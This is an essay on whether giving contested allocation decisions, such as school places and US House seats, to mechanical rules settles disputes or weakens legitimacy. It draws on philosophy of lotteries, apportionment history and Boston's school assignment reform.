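# Does handing contested allocation decisions to algorithms reduce conflict or erode legitimacy?

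## What it means for an algorithm to settle a dispute

Allocation means deciding who gets a good when there is not enough for everyone who wants it. Public institutions allocate places at popular schools, kidneys for transplant, subsidised flats and seats in legislatures. This creates resentment, because every choice turns somebody down, and that person may suspect a bad reason. Many institutions have therefore given the choice to an algorithm, which here means any rule that someone fixes in advance and then applies mechanically to every case. Some of these rules run on computers and learn from data, while others need only a table of points or a drum of numbered balls. Supporters hope that people who would fight an official's decision will accept the outcome of a rule. Critics reply that a rule may end an argument without answering the objections, and that people owe little respect to a decision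 nobody can explain to them.

### One school place, four ways to fill it

Suppose a comprehensive school has one place left and two children, Asha and Ben, have applied for it. Asha lives half a kilometre from the school. Ben lives three kilometres away, but his older sister is a pupil there.

An admissions officer could decide after reading both files and perhaps meeting both families. She can consider circumstances the forms don't cover and give the losing family her reasons. She may also give way to a pushy parent or a friendly councillor, and nobody outside the room would know.

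A formula would decide the case without her judgement. If the council awards 50 points for a sibling at the school and 30 for living within a kilometre, Ben wins, and anyone can check the sum.

To produce a predictive score, analysts fit a statistical model to earlier pupils' results and use it to estimate how much each child's grades would improve at this school. The child with the higher estimate gets the place. Neither family could have worked out the result beforehand, and even afterwards they may not be able to understand how it was reached.

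Or the council could hold a lottery. Once both children are in the draw, each has a one-in-two chance, and neither the sister nor the half-kilometre affects the result.

The philosopher Ben Saunders also considered an auction in *The Equality of Lotteries* (2008), written after a public outcry over the allocation of school places by lot in Brighton and Hove, England. He rejected the auction because families do not start with equal wealth, and because a child's schooling would depend on what the parents were able and willing to pay.

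### Where value choices enter

Formulas, scores and lotteries are all algorithms, and they all depend on value choices. A value choice is a decision about what should count in an allocation, such as need, merit, waiting time, closeness or equal chance. Somebody has to make several of these choices before any mechanical rule can run.

| Step | What somebody has to decide | In the school case |
|---|---|---|
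| Eligibility | Who may apply at all | Whether a child from across the council boundary may enter |
| Objective | What the allocation is for | Short journeys, siblings together, better grades or a mixed intake |
| Priorities and weights | Which applicants go ahead of others, and by how much | 50 points for a sibling against 30 for living close |
| Tie-break | How to order applicants who come out equal | A random number, or metres from the gate |
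| Input data | What to measure, and which records to trust | Straight line or walking route; which address counts when parents live apart |
| Overrides | Who may depart from the result, and when | A panel that hears cases of illness or hardship |

The weights can change who wins, even though they look like a clerical matter. If the 50 and the 30 were swapped, Asha would win instead, by the same margin. Arithmetic can't determine which criterion should get the larger weight.

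The objective goes deeper. Saunders notes that the point of a good can suggest who should have it: organs serve health, so perhaps they should go to the patients in most urgent need. But people disagree about the point. The philosopher Christian Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, takes a scarce treatment that could save either a young patient or an old one. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger. If ill people simply have a claim to treatment, age makes no difference. Designers who write a scoring rule around years of life saved have taken a side in that argument, whether or not they noticed. (The economist Zoë Hitzig has pressed a related complaint against mechanism design, the branch of economics that builds rules for assigning school places.)

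Even breaking a tie requires a choice. Jølstad (2023) distinguishes between holding a lottery, to stay impartial, and deciding by a secondary consideration that the main criteria left out. A council that ranks two children equal and then picks the one who lives forty metres nearer has taken the second option, and has therefore decided that a forty-metre difference may matter.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher points out that programmers have to translate a task into step-by-step instructions and then into code, with room for bias at both stages. He also borrows terms for describing overrides from the debate about military drones. A human can be "in the loop", so that nothing happens without a human command; "on the loop", so that the system acts but a human can stop it; or out of the loop. An override lets an official handle a hard case that the formula missed, but it also brings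 back the discretion that the formula was meant to remove.

### Accepting a rule, and having reason to

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those affected by a decision, that the decider had the right to make it and that they should accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this concept to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. Normative legitimacy depends on whether a procedure deserves acceptance, whatever people believe, and philosophers who study it ask what would justify an institution's power.

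Neither kind of legitimacy requires everyone to like the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so an institution can be unjust in some respect and still be legitimate. Asha's parents may think the council's weights are foolish but still accept that the council was entitled to set them.

People's belief that a rule is legitimate can differ from whether the rule deserves that belief. A majority may accept an admissions rule that shuts out a minority for no good reason, while a rule with excellent formal properties may convince nobody. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that people judge a system by their own, often mistaken, understanding of how it works. They expect people to weigh the outcome, the consistency of the process, and whether anyone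 gave them an explanation and treated them with respect. Statistical fairness measures capture little about explanation or respect. They have yet to conduct the planned interviews and surveys, so their framework is still a hypothesis.

The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes against Weber, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. The difference matters for algorithms because people can accept a rule without knowing how it works. For example, parents may be content with "a points system" and discover years later how points are awarded.

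Danaher describes different schools of thought on what would make a procedure deserve acceptance. Instrumentalists look only at how good the results are. Proceduralists look at qualities of the process, such as whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher holds a mixed view, because judging by results alone might justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and judging by process alone might justify a courteous, inclusive procedure that reliably led to bad decisions.

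### Settled, moved, postponed

A dispute is settled when people stop fighting over it. If they keep fighting, but over another part of the allocation rule, the dispute has moved. If they stop but later resume fighting over the same value choice, it was only postponed.

Suppose the council adopts its points formula and parents stop accusing officers of favouritism. If they also stop contesting who gets in, the formula has settled the dispute. If they start hiring surveyors to show that their houses fall inside the kilometre, the dispute has moved to the input data. If things stay quiet for ten years and a new council then reopens whether siblings should come ahead of neighbours, the formula has postponed the dispute.

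To tell these apart, the content of lawsuits and protests matters more than their number. Parents who sue because the council measured their road wrongly are relying on the rule, while parents who sue because ranking by distance favours expensive streets are challenging it. Repeal is strong evidence that a dispute was not settled, and the arguments for repeal show whether the dispute was old or new. Families who opt out by paying for a private school or moving house may never file a complaint, so there can be a good deal of discontent even when complaints are few. Frequent overrides suggest that officials or applicants do not trust the rule's results, though a modest number may prevent conflict. Surveys come closest to measuring perceived legitimacy directly, but a respondent who accepts a decision may only be resigned to it.

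A postponed dispute looks the same as a settled one until it resumes, so any judgment that a dispute is settled is provisional. That judgment is more reliable if the quiet has lasted through changes such as a new government or higher stakes, and if the losers had the means to object throughout. Even then, the quiet is evidence that people accept the outcome but doesn't show whether they should.

### When a fair draw makes a fair result

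Rawls classified procedures by how they relate to just outcomes, and the entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* sets out his examples. Perfect procedural justice guarantees the just outcome, as when two people share a cake by having one cut and the other choose, so that each gets at least half by her own estimate. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because the just outcome is to convict the guilty and free the innocent, but no set of court rules achieves this every time. A lottery is an example of pure procedural justice. No particular winner is the right one, and the outcome is just because the organisers ran the draw fairly.

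An institution in a bitter dispute would most like to have pure procedural justice, because the losers of such a draw can complain only that someone rigged it. But the draw between Asha and Ben is purely procedural only if neither has a stronger claim to the place, and the families will see it that way only if they already agree that the two claims are equal. If Asha's parents think neighbours should come first, they have their own standard for the right result, and by that standard a coin toss gets it wrong half the time.

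Saunders distinguishes a fair lottery, which gives each side the same chance, from a just one, which suits the conflict. Tossing a fair coin between two claimants whose claims are very unequal is therefore fair but not just. He adds that an official who uses some difference to choose between supposedly equal claimants is either denying that their claims were equal or favouring one of them on irrelevant grounds. So the argument over whether to draw lots is very often about whether the claims are equal, which a draw cannot decide.

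### Why equal claims might call for a lottery

If Asha and Ben have equal claims, most people would find it unfair for the officer to give the place to whichever child she likes instead of tossing a coin. Yet the coin adds no expected value. If giving the place to either child does the same amount of good, v, a coin toss has an expected value of ½v + ½v, which is also v. The philosopher John Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that utilitarian reasoning of this sort is inadequate to the question of how to choose.

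Piller reconstructs Broome's own answer. When a reason to give someone a good is also a duty owed to that person, Broome calls it a claim. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which means treating equal claims equally. It concerns only how people fare relative to one another. If two children have equal claims to one place, giving it to neither would therefore be perfectly fair. But that would waste the place, and the benefit of filling it can outweigh the loss of fairness. A lottery is then second best. The outcome is still unequal, but the officer has treated the children equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance. She would not have done so if she had simply handed the place to Ben.

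The theory also explains why people might refuse to settle a dispute by chance. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than let a sibling win by a coin toss. On Broome's account, they have a reasonable objection about fairness, even if they are wrong to stay at home. People have to judge case by case whether the benefit is worth the unfairness, and Piller remarks that for Broome no algorithm can replace that judgement.

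Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, whom Piller quotes, defend lotteries more optimistically, as a way to divide something indivisible equally. If there are G units of the good and P people entitled to it, each person receives a G/P chance. Piller objects that when two people halve a cake, nothing is left over, but when two children each receive a half chance at a school place, one of them still gets the whole place. On this view, a losing family is right to feel that it has not had its share.

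The main objection to Broome concerns claims of unequal strength, for which he recommends a weighted lottery that gives the stronger claim a better chance and the weaker one still some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker replied with a case where one person needs a medicine to save her life and another to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, the weights would be about 999 to 1. If that lottery were held a thousand times, on average one person would die so that someone else could keep a finger. Hooker thinks it completely fair just to give the medicine to the person who would die without it.

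Piller accepts the verdict but denies that it refutes Broome, since letting the much stronger claim lose would be a large unfairness, which Broome's theory also counts. He thinks lotteries are appropriate when claims are close. If two people with equal needs deserve a fifty-fifty chance, it would be odd for one of them to lose his chance entirely because he turned out to be very slightly less needy. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives lotteries a smaller role. He gives fairness in the outcome strict priority, so the fairness of a draw can never compensate for a less fair outcome. Broome himself thinks fairness can be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argued that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway.

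Before an algorithm can settle a dispute, someone at the institution has to decide which differences between applicants are large enough to count. This is the hard part, because the applicants will disagree about it.

### Three views of what rules do to conflict

The historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt mechanical rules when people do not trust their judgement. This is the best-known account of why institutions turn to such rules. Porter set it out in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996). One of his examples is income tax. A body of wise "accountant-kings" might set each person's bill better than the tax code does, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. A rule eases that suspicion by leaving officials less room to play favourites. Those who calculate by rule still hold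 power, but it rests on what Porter calls a "presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them decide because they appear to have no say in the answer.

His main case is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways within a patronage system, overseen by congressmen who wanted projects for their own districts. Under a 1936 law, a flood-control project could be built only if its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, then came to hearings and made the Corps explain its traffic forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

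The rule did restrain favouritism, but the conflict shifted to how benefits were measured. It was worst on the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same dam. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The open conflict lasted more than a decade and pushed the government towards uniform methods and outside economists. Porter's theory thus supports the claim that it is hard to lobby the person who applies a rule. It doesn't support the broader slogan that nobody can lobby a rule, because people can still lobby those who write it or choose what to measure.

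Decision-makers can also win acceptance without rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Victorian accountants and actuaries fended off standard methods by asking the public to rely on their skill. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, Porter said that the authority to deviate from the rules gives people power, but that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to use it. If so, a mechanical rule should help most where officials are least trusted.

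Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and algorithms limit both. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so constrain what humans can do. He thinks people whom the state coerces should be able to examine and criticise the factors that produce the result, so telling them roughly what a system is for is not enough. Trade secrecy makes this harder, and so do machine-learning methods whose outputs even their programmers cannot fully explain. Asha's parents cannot challenge the reasons Ben got the place if the programmers cannot explain them.

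Most of this applies to the predictive score. A points table is easy to understand, and a lottery is easier still, although losers get no reason for losing beyond the draw itself. Danaher also grants that algorithms can be more accurate than officials, and he takes seriously, without endorsing, Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation might protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Because he sees a trade-off, he does not recommend dismantling the systems. He differs most from Porter in his view of calm. People may welcome a system for its good results while understanding less and less about how it reaches them. A dispute could then be thoroughly settled, and the procedure widely seen as legitimate, even as it became less deserving of that trust.

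Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, two American legal scholars, doubted that the calm would last. Their book *Tragic Choices* (1978) is about goods so important that any way of rationing them offends some deeply held value. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book considers markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom, and finds each of them untenable. Societies therefore mix methods and keep changing them. People challenge the accepted method over the values it neglects, a reform follows, and in time the reform is challenged too, so every allocation rule postpones the dispute, in the sense used here.

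The reviewer complained that the book has no theory of the tension between values and methods. The book's claim that allocation rules go through cycles is also hard to refute, since a rule that has kept the peace for thirty years may just be early in its cycle. The book says of lotteries that "the arbitrariness of the approach makes the losers feel helpless and depersonalized". Conall Boyle (2008) quotes this line in *Choices both tragic and gay* and notes that the book gives no evidence for it.

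Boyle guesses that how acceptable a lottery is depends on the size of the prize and the number of people in the draw. Two patients needing one kidney is the worst case, while a military draft is easier to bear because millions share the risk. He expects a lottery to be harder to justify when the choice is more tragic. But he also thinks that explanation and experience help, citing research for the Sutton Trust, an education charity, which found that parents who thought the matter over calmly could come to see a ballot for school places as the least bad option. Calabresi and Bobbitt would expect objections to build up as people learn what a rule leaves out, whereas Boyle would expect them to fade as people get used to the rule.

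## US House seats: a formula replaces a vote

The United States redivides the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states after each ten-yearly census, a process called apportionment. Congress used to do this by passing a law, so members had to vote on whether their own states should lose seats. Since 1941 a single formula has done it without a vote. That is long enough to test Calabresi and Bobbitt's expectation that objections to any allocation rule build up over time.

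### The decade without a reapportionment

Congress long avoided the worst of the conflict by adding seats. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, describe a norm under which the House usually grew enough after each census that no state lost a seat. It grew from 105 members after the 1790 census to 435 after the 1910 census. By then members had to sit at long tables because there was no room for desks. In January 1921 the House voted 276 to 83 to stay at 435 instead of growing to 483. At 435, eleven states would lose a total of twelve seats to other states.

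Congress enacted no reapportionment for the next eight years. A plan for 460 seats went back to committee by 172 votes to 168, and in 1927 a bill for 435 seats failed by 187 to 199. The 1920 census was the first to find more people in towns and cities than in the countryside, and many speeches dwelt on this. Ira Hersey of Maine warned that seats would move to big cities because of their "large alien populations". Other members said the census was inaccurate.

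Napolio and Jenkins analysed eight of the decade's roll calls to see which of these concerns affected votes. After controlling for party, ideology and the seats at stake, they found no evidence that members from rural districts voted differently. The prospect of losing a seat had a large effect. On the final vote in 1929, members from the eleven states due to lose seats, including Maine, were 64 percentage points less likely to vote yes than members from states due to gain them.

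The 1929 law that ended the deadlock kept the House at 435 seats and made reapportionment automatic. Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now* explains that Congress could still pass its own apportionment after a census, but if it did nothing, seats would be reassigned using the method it had last used. Before the law, a deadlock had left every state's number of seats unchanged.

John Rankin of Mississippi, another state due to lose a seat, attacked the plan in a national radio debate. Gasaway, in *scale and the electoral college*, quotes his complaint that it would surrender "one of the sacred principles of legislative government".

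To win votes, the bill's sponsor, Edward Fenn of Connecticut, also struck out a requirement that states draw compact districts with nearly equal populations. State legislatures could then draw districts that protected their party's sitting members, even in a state that lost a seat. Republicans whose party controlled their state legislature were 23 percentage points more likely to support the bill than Republicans whose opponents controlled it. Napolio and Jenkins conclude that the compromise shifted the conflict from apportionment in Congress to redistricting in the states, where few federal limits applied until the Supreme Court imposed some in the 1960s.

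### Two ways to round

A state's exact share of the seats is almost never a whole number, so every method has to deal with fractions. Suppose a country has ten seats and two states, one with 1.45 million people and the other with 8.55 million. At one seat per million people, their exact shares are 1.45 and 8.55 seats.

Webster's method, named after Senator Daniel Webster, rounds at one half, so the small state gets 1 seat and the large state gets 9. If the rounded numbers did not add up to ten, officials would adjust the number of people per seat until they did.

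The current method, called equal proportions or Huntington-Hill, starts by giving every state one seat. It then hands out the remaining seats one at a time. Each goes to the state with the highest value of

P / √(n(n + 1))

where P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already has. In the example, the large state wins every round until it has eight seats. Its value, in millions, is then 8.55/√72, or about 1.008. The small state still has one seat, and its value is 1.45/√2, or about 1.025. The tenth seat therefore goes to the small state, and the result is 2 and 8.

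The square root arises because the method minimises the ratio between states' district sizes. Suppose states A and B, with populations P_A and P_B, have a and b seats and are competing for one more. In a close contest, whichever state wins the seat ends up with the smaller districts. If A wins it, B's districts are larger by a factor of P_B(a + 1)/(P_A·b). If B wins it, A's districts are larger by a factor of P_A(b + 1)/(P_B·a). A should get the seat if the first factor is smaller, which rearranges to P_A/√(a(a + 1)) > P_B/√(b(b + 1)).

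Webster's method minimises the difference in how much of a representative each person has. In the example the two measures point in opposite directions:

| | Webster: 1 and 9 seats | Equal proportions: 2 and 8 seats |
|---|---|---|
| People per seat, small state | 1,450,000 | 725,000 |
| People per seat, large state | 950,000 | 1,068,750 |
| How much bigger the larger district is | 53% | 47% |
| Gap in seats per million people | 0.36 | 0.44 |

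Other methods minimise other measures of inequality. The Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* covers six of them and finds that each is the fairest by at least one test. Dean's method, for example, minimises the difference in district size counted in people instead of as a percentage. Somebody has to choose a measure before arithmetic can show which method suits it.

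In 1929, a committee of mathematicians from the National Academy of Sciences recommended the method of equal proportions. They chose it because it minimises percentage differences in both district size and representation per person, and because it fell in the middle of the five methods they considered, between those that favour large states more and those that favour small states more. The second reason is weak, since which method falls in the middle depends on which methods are considered. The mathematician H. Peyton Young, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, later calculated that equal proportions favours small states by 3 to 4 per cent, and he urged Congress to return to Webster's method.

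### One seat in 1941 and another in 1992

When Congress wrote equal proportions into law in 1941, members knew the method would give an additional seat to Arkansas, a Democratic state, instead of Michigan, which leaned Republican. The Supreme Court noted in *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992) that the vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill. Democrats could cite the mathematicians' recommendation, but the votes suggest that many members cared more about the seat than about how inequality was measured.

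Nobody challenged an apportionment method in court until 1991, when Montana and Massachusetts sued separately, according to Ernst in *Apportionment Methods for the House of Representatives and the Court Challenge*. Montana had lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census, which left it with a single district of 803,655 people when the national average was 572,466. Montana pointed out that with two seats, each district would have had about 402,000 people, which is closer to the average. It asked for Dean's method or another that would have given it the second seat. Dean's method would have taken that seat from Washington State and left the other 48 states unchanged.

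A panel of three federal judges agreed with Montana and struck down the 1941 law, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. The Court observed that Montana's districts would be closer to the average in numbers of people but further from it in percentage terms. Justice Stevens wrote that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" to the question of which measure was better, so Congress was free to choose.

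Montana had also objected that seats now moved without a vote. Stevens replied that an efficient procedure that avoids partisan controversy "supports the legitimacy of congressional action", as long as the rule remains open to challenge and change. This claim concerns normative legitimacy and answers part of Rankin's complaint, because a later Congress can take back control of the decision. Stevens added that the states and the nation had accepted the results for half a century.

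### From the formula to the count

Only the state populations in the formula change from one census to the next, and states that narrowly missed a seat began to contest those counts. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a seat to Washington because the Census Bureau had added federal employees stationed overseas to their home states' populations. Massachusetts sued and won in a federal district court, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1992. After the 2000 census, Utah lost a seat to North Carolina and argued that if soldiers abroad counted, its Mormon missionaries abroad should too. Federal judges dismissed that suit in 2001.

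Utah then challenged imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating how many people live at addresses where it has failed to get an answer. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration", and Utah argued that an estimate is not one. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002) the Supreme Court allowed imputation on the limited scale the Bureau had used, after it had exhausted its efforts to reach people. The argument returned in 2025, when Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman, two Florida political groups and some of their officers sued over the statistical methods in the 2020 census. They lost in July 2026 and appealed to the Supreme Court. In October the Department of Justice asked the justices to uphold that result in its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, arguing that the plaintiffs had no standing and had sued too late.

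These suits were about a seat or two. A much larger dispute is whether immigrants without permanent status should count at all. The Fourteenth Amendment bases apportionment on "the whole number of persons in each State". In his first term, President Trump tried to add a citizenship question to the census and, near the end of the term, to leave unauthorised immigrants out of the 2020 apportionment. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the pandemic delayed the work until President Biden took office, and he dropped the plan. House Republicans passed a bill in 2024 to exclude all noncitizens from apportionment, but it did not become law.

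In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed to make a similar change by regulation. Its rule would exclude noncitizens without green cards, which grant permanent residence. That covers many people in the country lawfully, including refugees and people with asylum, as Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power* points out. For everyone else, the "usual residence" would be the place where the person had lawfully stayed for the most days between January 3 and April 1. Missouri, which had sued to have unauthorised immigrants excluded, dropped its case once the proposal appeared.

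The two sides disagree about what makes someone part of a state's population. The Bureau argues that the people it would exclude are not "true inhabitants", because they lack sufficient ties and allegiance to the United States. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, replies that the Constitution uses the word "persons", and that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment considered counting only citizens and rejected the idea. It also warns that the Bureau has not tested the immigration records it would use, and that some families, including citizens, would be too afraid to answer the census.

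The earlier rulings give the administration some support because they left officials broad discretion over the count. But the overseas cases were about whether to add people who were absent from a state, while the new rule would remove people who live in one. Removing them is harder to reconcile with the amendment's wording.

The public had filed nearly 150,000 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that most opposed the rule. In the House, 153 Democrats wrote against it and 45 Republicans wrote in support. New York's attorney general had already said she was considering a lawsuit. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal, and the Bureau has until April 2028 to send Congress the exact census questions.

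### Which part was settled

The dispute over rounding is about as settled as a political dispute can be. According to the Census Bureau's history, the disagreement over method came back every ten years until Congress permanently adopted one after the 1940 census. Since then both parties have held power many times, and states that lost out have been able to object. Two bills in the early 1980s to change the formula got no further than hearings, and the 1991 lawsuits failed. Some of this quiet may be inertia, since changing the formula takes a new law. Even so, the record goes against Calabresi and Bobbitt, at least for this part of the allocation.

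A sceptic can reply that Congress accepted the formula because little depends on which formula it uses. After the 2010 census, Webster's method would have moved one seat from Rhode Island to North Carolina, and Dean's would have moved one from California to Montana. If low stakes explain why the formula lasted, it is weak evidence that people would accept a formula for allocating goods they care about more.

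The reply is right about the choice between these formulas but less convincing about the decision to make reapportionment automatic, which affects many more seats. In the 1920s Congress failed to move twelve seats. After the 1990 census nineteen seats moved, and thirteen states lost at least one, without any vote in Congress. Low stakes don't always prevent conflict either. In 1941 Congress split along party lines over a single seat. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that leaving out unauthorised immigrants would have shifted only three seats, though the current proposal would exclude more people than that. A 2025 study cited by Roll Call found that such an exclusion would have had a roughly neutral effect on party control of the House since 1980. The dispute is still bitter, partly because it is also about who belongs to the country.

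That fight began before the formula and has since moved to the input data. The original Constitution counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person, and Hersey was complaining about "alien populations" before reapportionment became automatic. The laws of 1929 and 1941 changed where a party could act on its view of who should count. In the 1920s, members who disliked the census results could block a reapportionment bill. Now the seats follow from the count, so anyone who wants a different result has to change the count or persuade Congress to change the law. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census aide, told Axios, in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), that the administration was using the residence rules as "a back door". An administration can try to rewrite those rules by regulation, while a new formula would need a vote in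 both houses.

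## Boston: a school assignment rule that removed gaming

Unlike the House formula, which uses population counts, a school assignment rule depends partly on lists that families submit, and a family that understands the rule may do better by misstating its preferences. Boston had such a rule until July 20, 2005, when the School Committee, which governs the city's public schools, voted unanimously to replace it. Four economists, including Abdulkadiroğlu and Pathak, had advised the district for nearly two years, and their paper *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) is the main source on the reform.

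### How the two rules fill seats

Each spring, parents of children entering kindergarten or grades 1, 6 or 9 could list up to five schools. The city had three zones, and a child could attend any school in her zone or within a mile of home, as O'Brien and Hill explain in *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan* (2020). All the high schools, and a few elementary and middle schools, took children from the whole city.

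For half the seats at most schools, the district ranked children in this order:

1. children who already attended the school or one that fed into it
2. children with a sibling at the school who also lived in its walk zone, which reached one mile from an elementary school and two miles from a high school
3. other children with a sibling there
4. other children in the walk zone
5. everyone else

Random numbers broke ties. For the other half of the seats, living in the walk zone gave no advantage.

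The district then gave each school's seats to the children who had listed it first, in priority order. Those places were final. It next considered the remaining children's second choices, but only at schools with seats left, and continued this way down the lists. Economists call this procedure the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance.

The old rule gave first choices to as many children as it could, but a child's priority at a school counted only against others who had ranked the school equally high. If she ranked it second, she lost to anyone who had ranked it first, however high her priority.

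The new rule was deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It makes every place provisional until the end:

1. Each child applies to her first choice. If a school has too many applicants, the district provisionally gives its seats to those with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on her list. The district ranks the new applicants together with the children who hold provisional seats there. It keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, including any who had a seat a moment ago.
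3. The district repeats the second step until no rejected child has a school left to try. All places then become final.

A child who fails to get her first choice can therefore still use her full priority at her second.

### Three children and three seats

An example from the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* by Che, Grenet and He (2025) shows the difference. The names and family details are added here. Three schools, Elm, Oak and Pine, have one seat each and give siblings priority over children who live within walking distance.

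| | Luis | Maya | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | Oak, Elm, Pine | Elm, Oak, Pine | Elm, Oak, Pine |
| Has a sibling at | Elm | Oak | no school |
| Can walk to | Oak | Pine | Elm |

The priority order at Elm is therefore Luis, Nina, Maya, and at Oak it is Maya, Luis, Nina.

Suppose all three families list their schools honestly under the old rule. Luis is the only child to put Oak first, so he gets it. Maya and Nina both put Elm first, and Nina gets the seat because she lives nearby. Maya has the strongest claim to Oak, her second choice, but Luis already has the only seat, so she goes to Pine. If her parents had falsely put Oak first, she would have beaten Luis and got her second choice instead of her third.

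Under deferred acceptance, Maya again loses Elm to Nina. She then applies to Oak and displaces Luis, who applies to Elm and displaces Nina. Nina applies to Oak, is rejected, and goes to Pine. Maya now gets Oak with an honest list, and lying couldn't get her into Elm, the only school she prefers, because Nina outranks her there. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, meaning no child can gain by misreporting her preferences.

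Nina does worse than she did under the old rule when everyone was honest, but that earlier result would not have lasted once parents ranked schools strategically. Once Maya's parents put Oak first, Luis's parents would do best to put Elm first, and the children would end up where deferred acceptance puts them. Che and colleagues report a general theorem. If every family knew everyone else's preferences and priorities and responded as well as possible, the old rule would lead only to assignments that respect priorities, and deferred acceptance picks the best of these for the children. Real families know much less, so the result under the old rule depended on which of them had worked out how to rank schools strategically.

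### What the district's records showed

District staff doubted at first that parents were being strategic. The economists asked them to name the most popular elementary school, and they named the Lyndon. When the economists asked if every nearby family listed it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families listed it first but only 45 listed it second.

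If a school had more first-choice applicants than seats, a family that listed it second had no chance there and wasted a choice it could have used on a school with space. The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation, advised parents who put a popular school first to choose a less popular one as a "safe" second. The district's own guide told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools".

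Many families didn't follow this advice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues analysed the lists of 15,135 pupils from 2001–02 and found that 2,910 (19 per cent) had put two such oversubscribed schools at the top. Of these, 782 got none of the schools on their lists, and they made up four fifths of all the pupils in that position.

That comparison exaggerates the harm from the ranking mistake, because families who want two very popular schools are likely to be disappointed under any rule. The economists therefore reran the assignment without the wasted second choice and found that 63 of the 782 pupils would have got another school on their list. This small number is a minimum, because it covers only one kind of mistake, the kind researchers can spot without knowing what a family really wanted.

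The mistake was especially common at citywide schools. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, but another 536 families still listed it second. The economists suspected that these families had no neighbourhood parents' group to advise them. At a public hearing in June 2005, a parent who had been through the process twelve times described telling callers not to list their favourite school first. The parent said the rule angered parents who figured it out and hurt those who didn't. The economists selected this testimony to support their case, but it is consistent with the records.

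Superintendent Thomas Payzant made the same argument to the committee, writing that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise or do it badly. On this view, strategy-proofness is a form of equal access, in which two children with the same priorities and preferences should have the same chance, whether or not their parents have studied last year's application figures. Staff also expected to be able to give parents the simple advice to list schools in their true order of preference, though parents in other cities have not always trusted it.

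The change had a public relations drawback. When the economists ran both rules on the same lists, the old one gave 77.9 per cent of elementary applicants their stated first choice and deferred acceptance gave 73.7 per cent. The old rule's figure overstated how many families got the school they most wanted, because some had listed a different school first.

### A defence of the old rule

Some parents liked being able to strategise. One told a 2005 hearing that the new system "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". Abdulkadiroğlu, one of the four advisers, later developed a similar objection with Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (2009), which quotes the parent's remark. They argued that deferred acceptance uses only the order of a family's preferences, while the old rule let families show how strong those preferences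 were.

Suppose three children rank three one-seat schools in the same order, and nobody has priority. Two of them value the best school at 4, the middle one at 1 and the worst at 0. The third values them at 3, 2 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, each child has a one-in-three chance of each school, for an expected value of 5/3, or about 1.67.

Under the old rule, the third family does better by ranking the middle school first. Their child is then certain to get that school, which is worth 2. Each of the other two children has an even chance of getting the best school or the worst, which is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. All three gain because the child who minds least about missing the best school no longer competes for it.

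The authors proved that the old rule is at least as good for every family, measured by average value, when all children rank the schools identically, no school has priorities and families strategise well. They also argued that it can help children without priority get into good schools and may benefit families who strategise badly.

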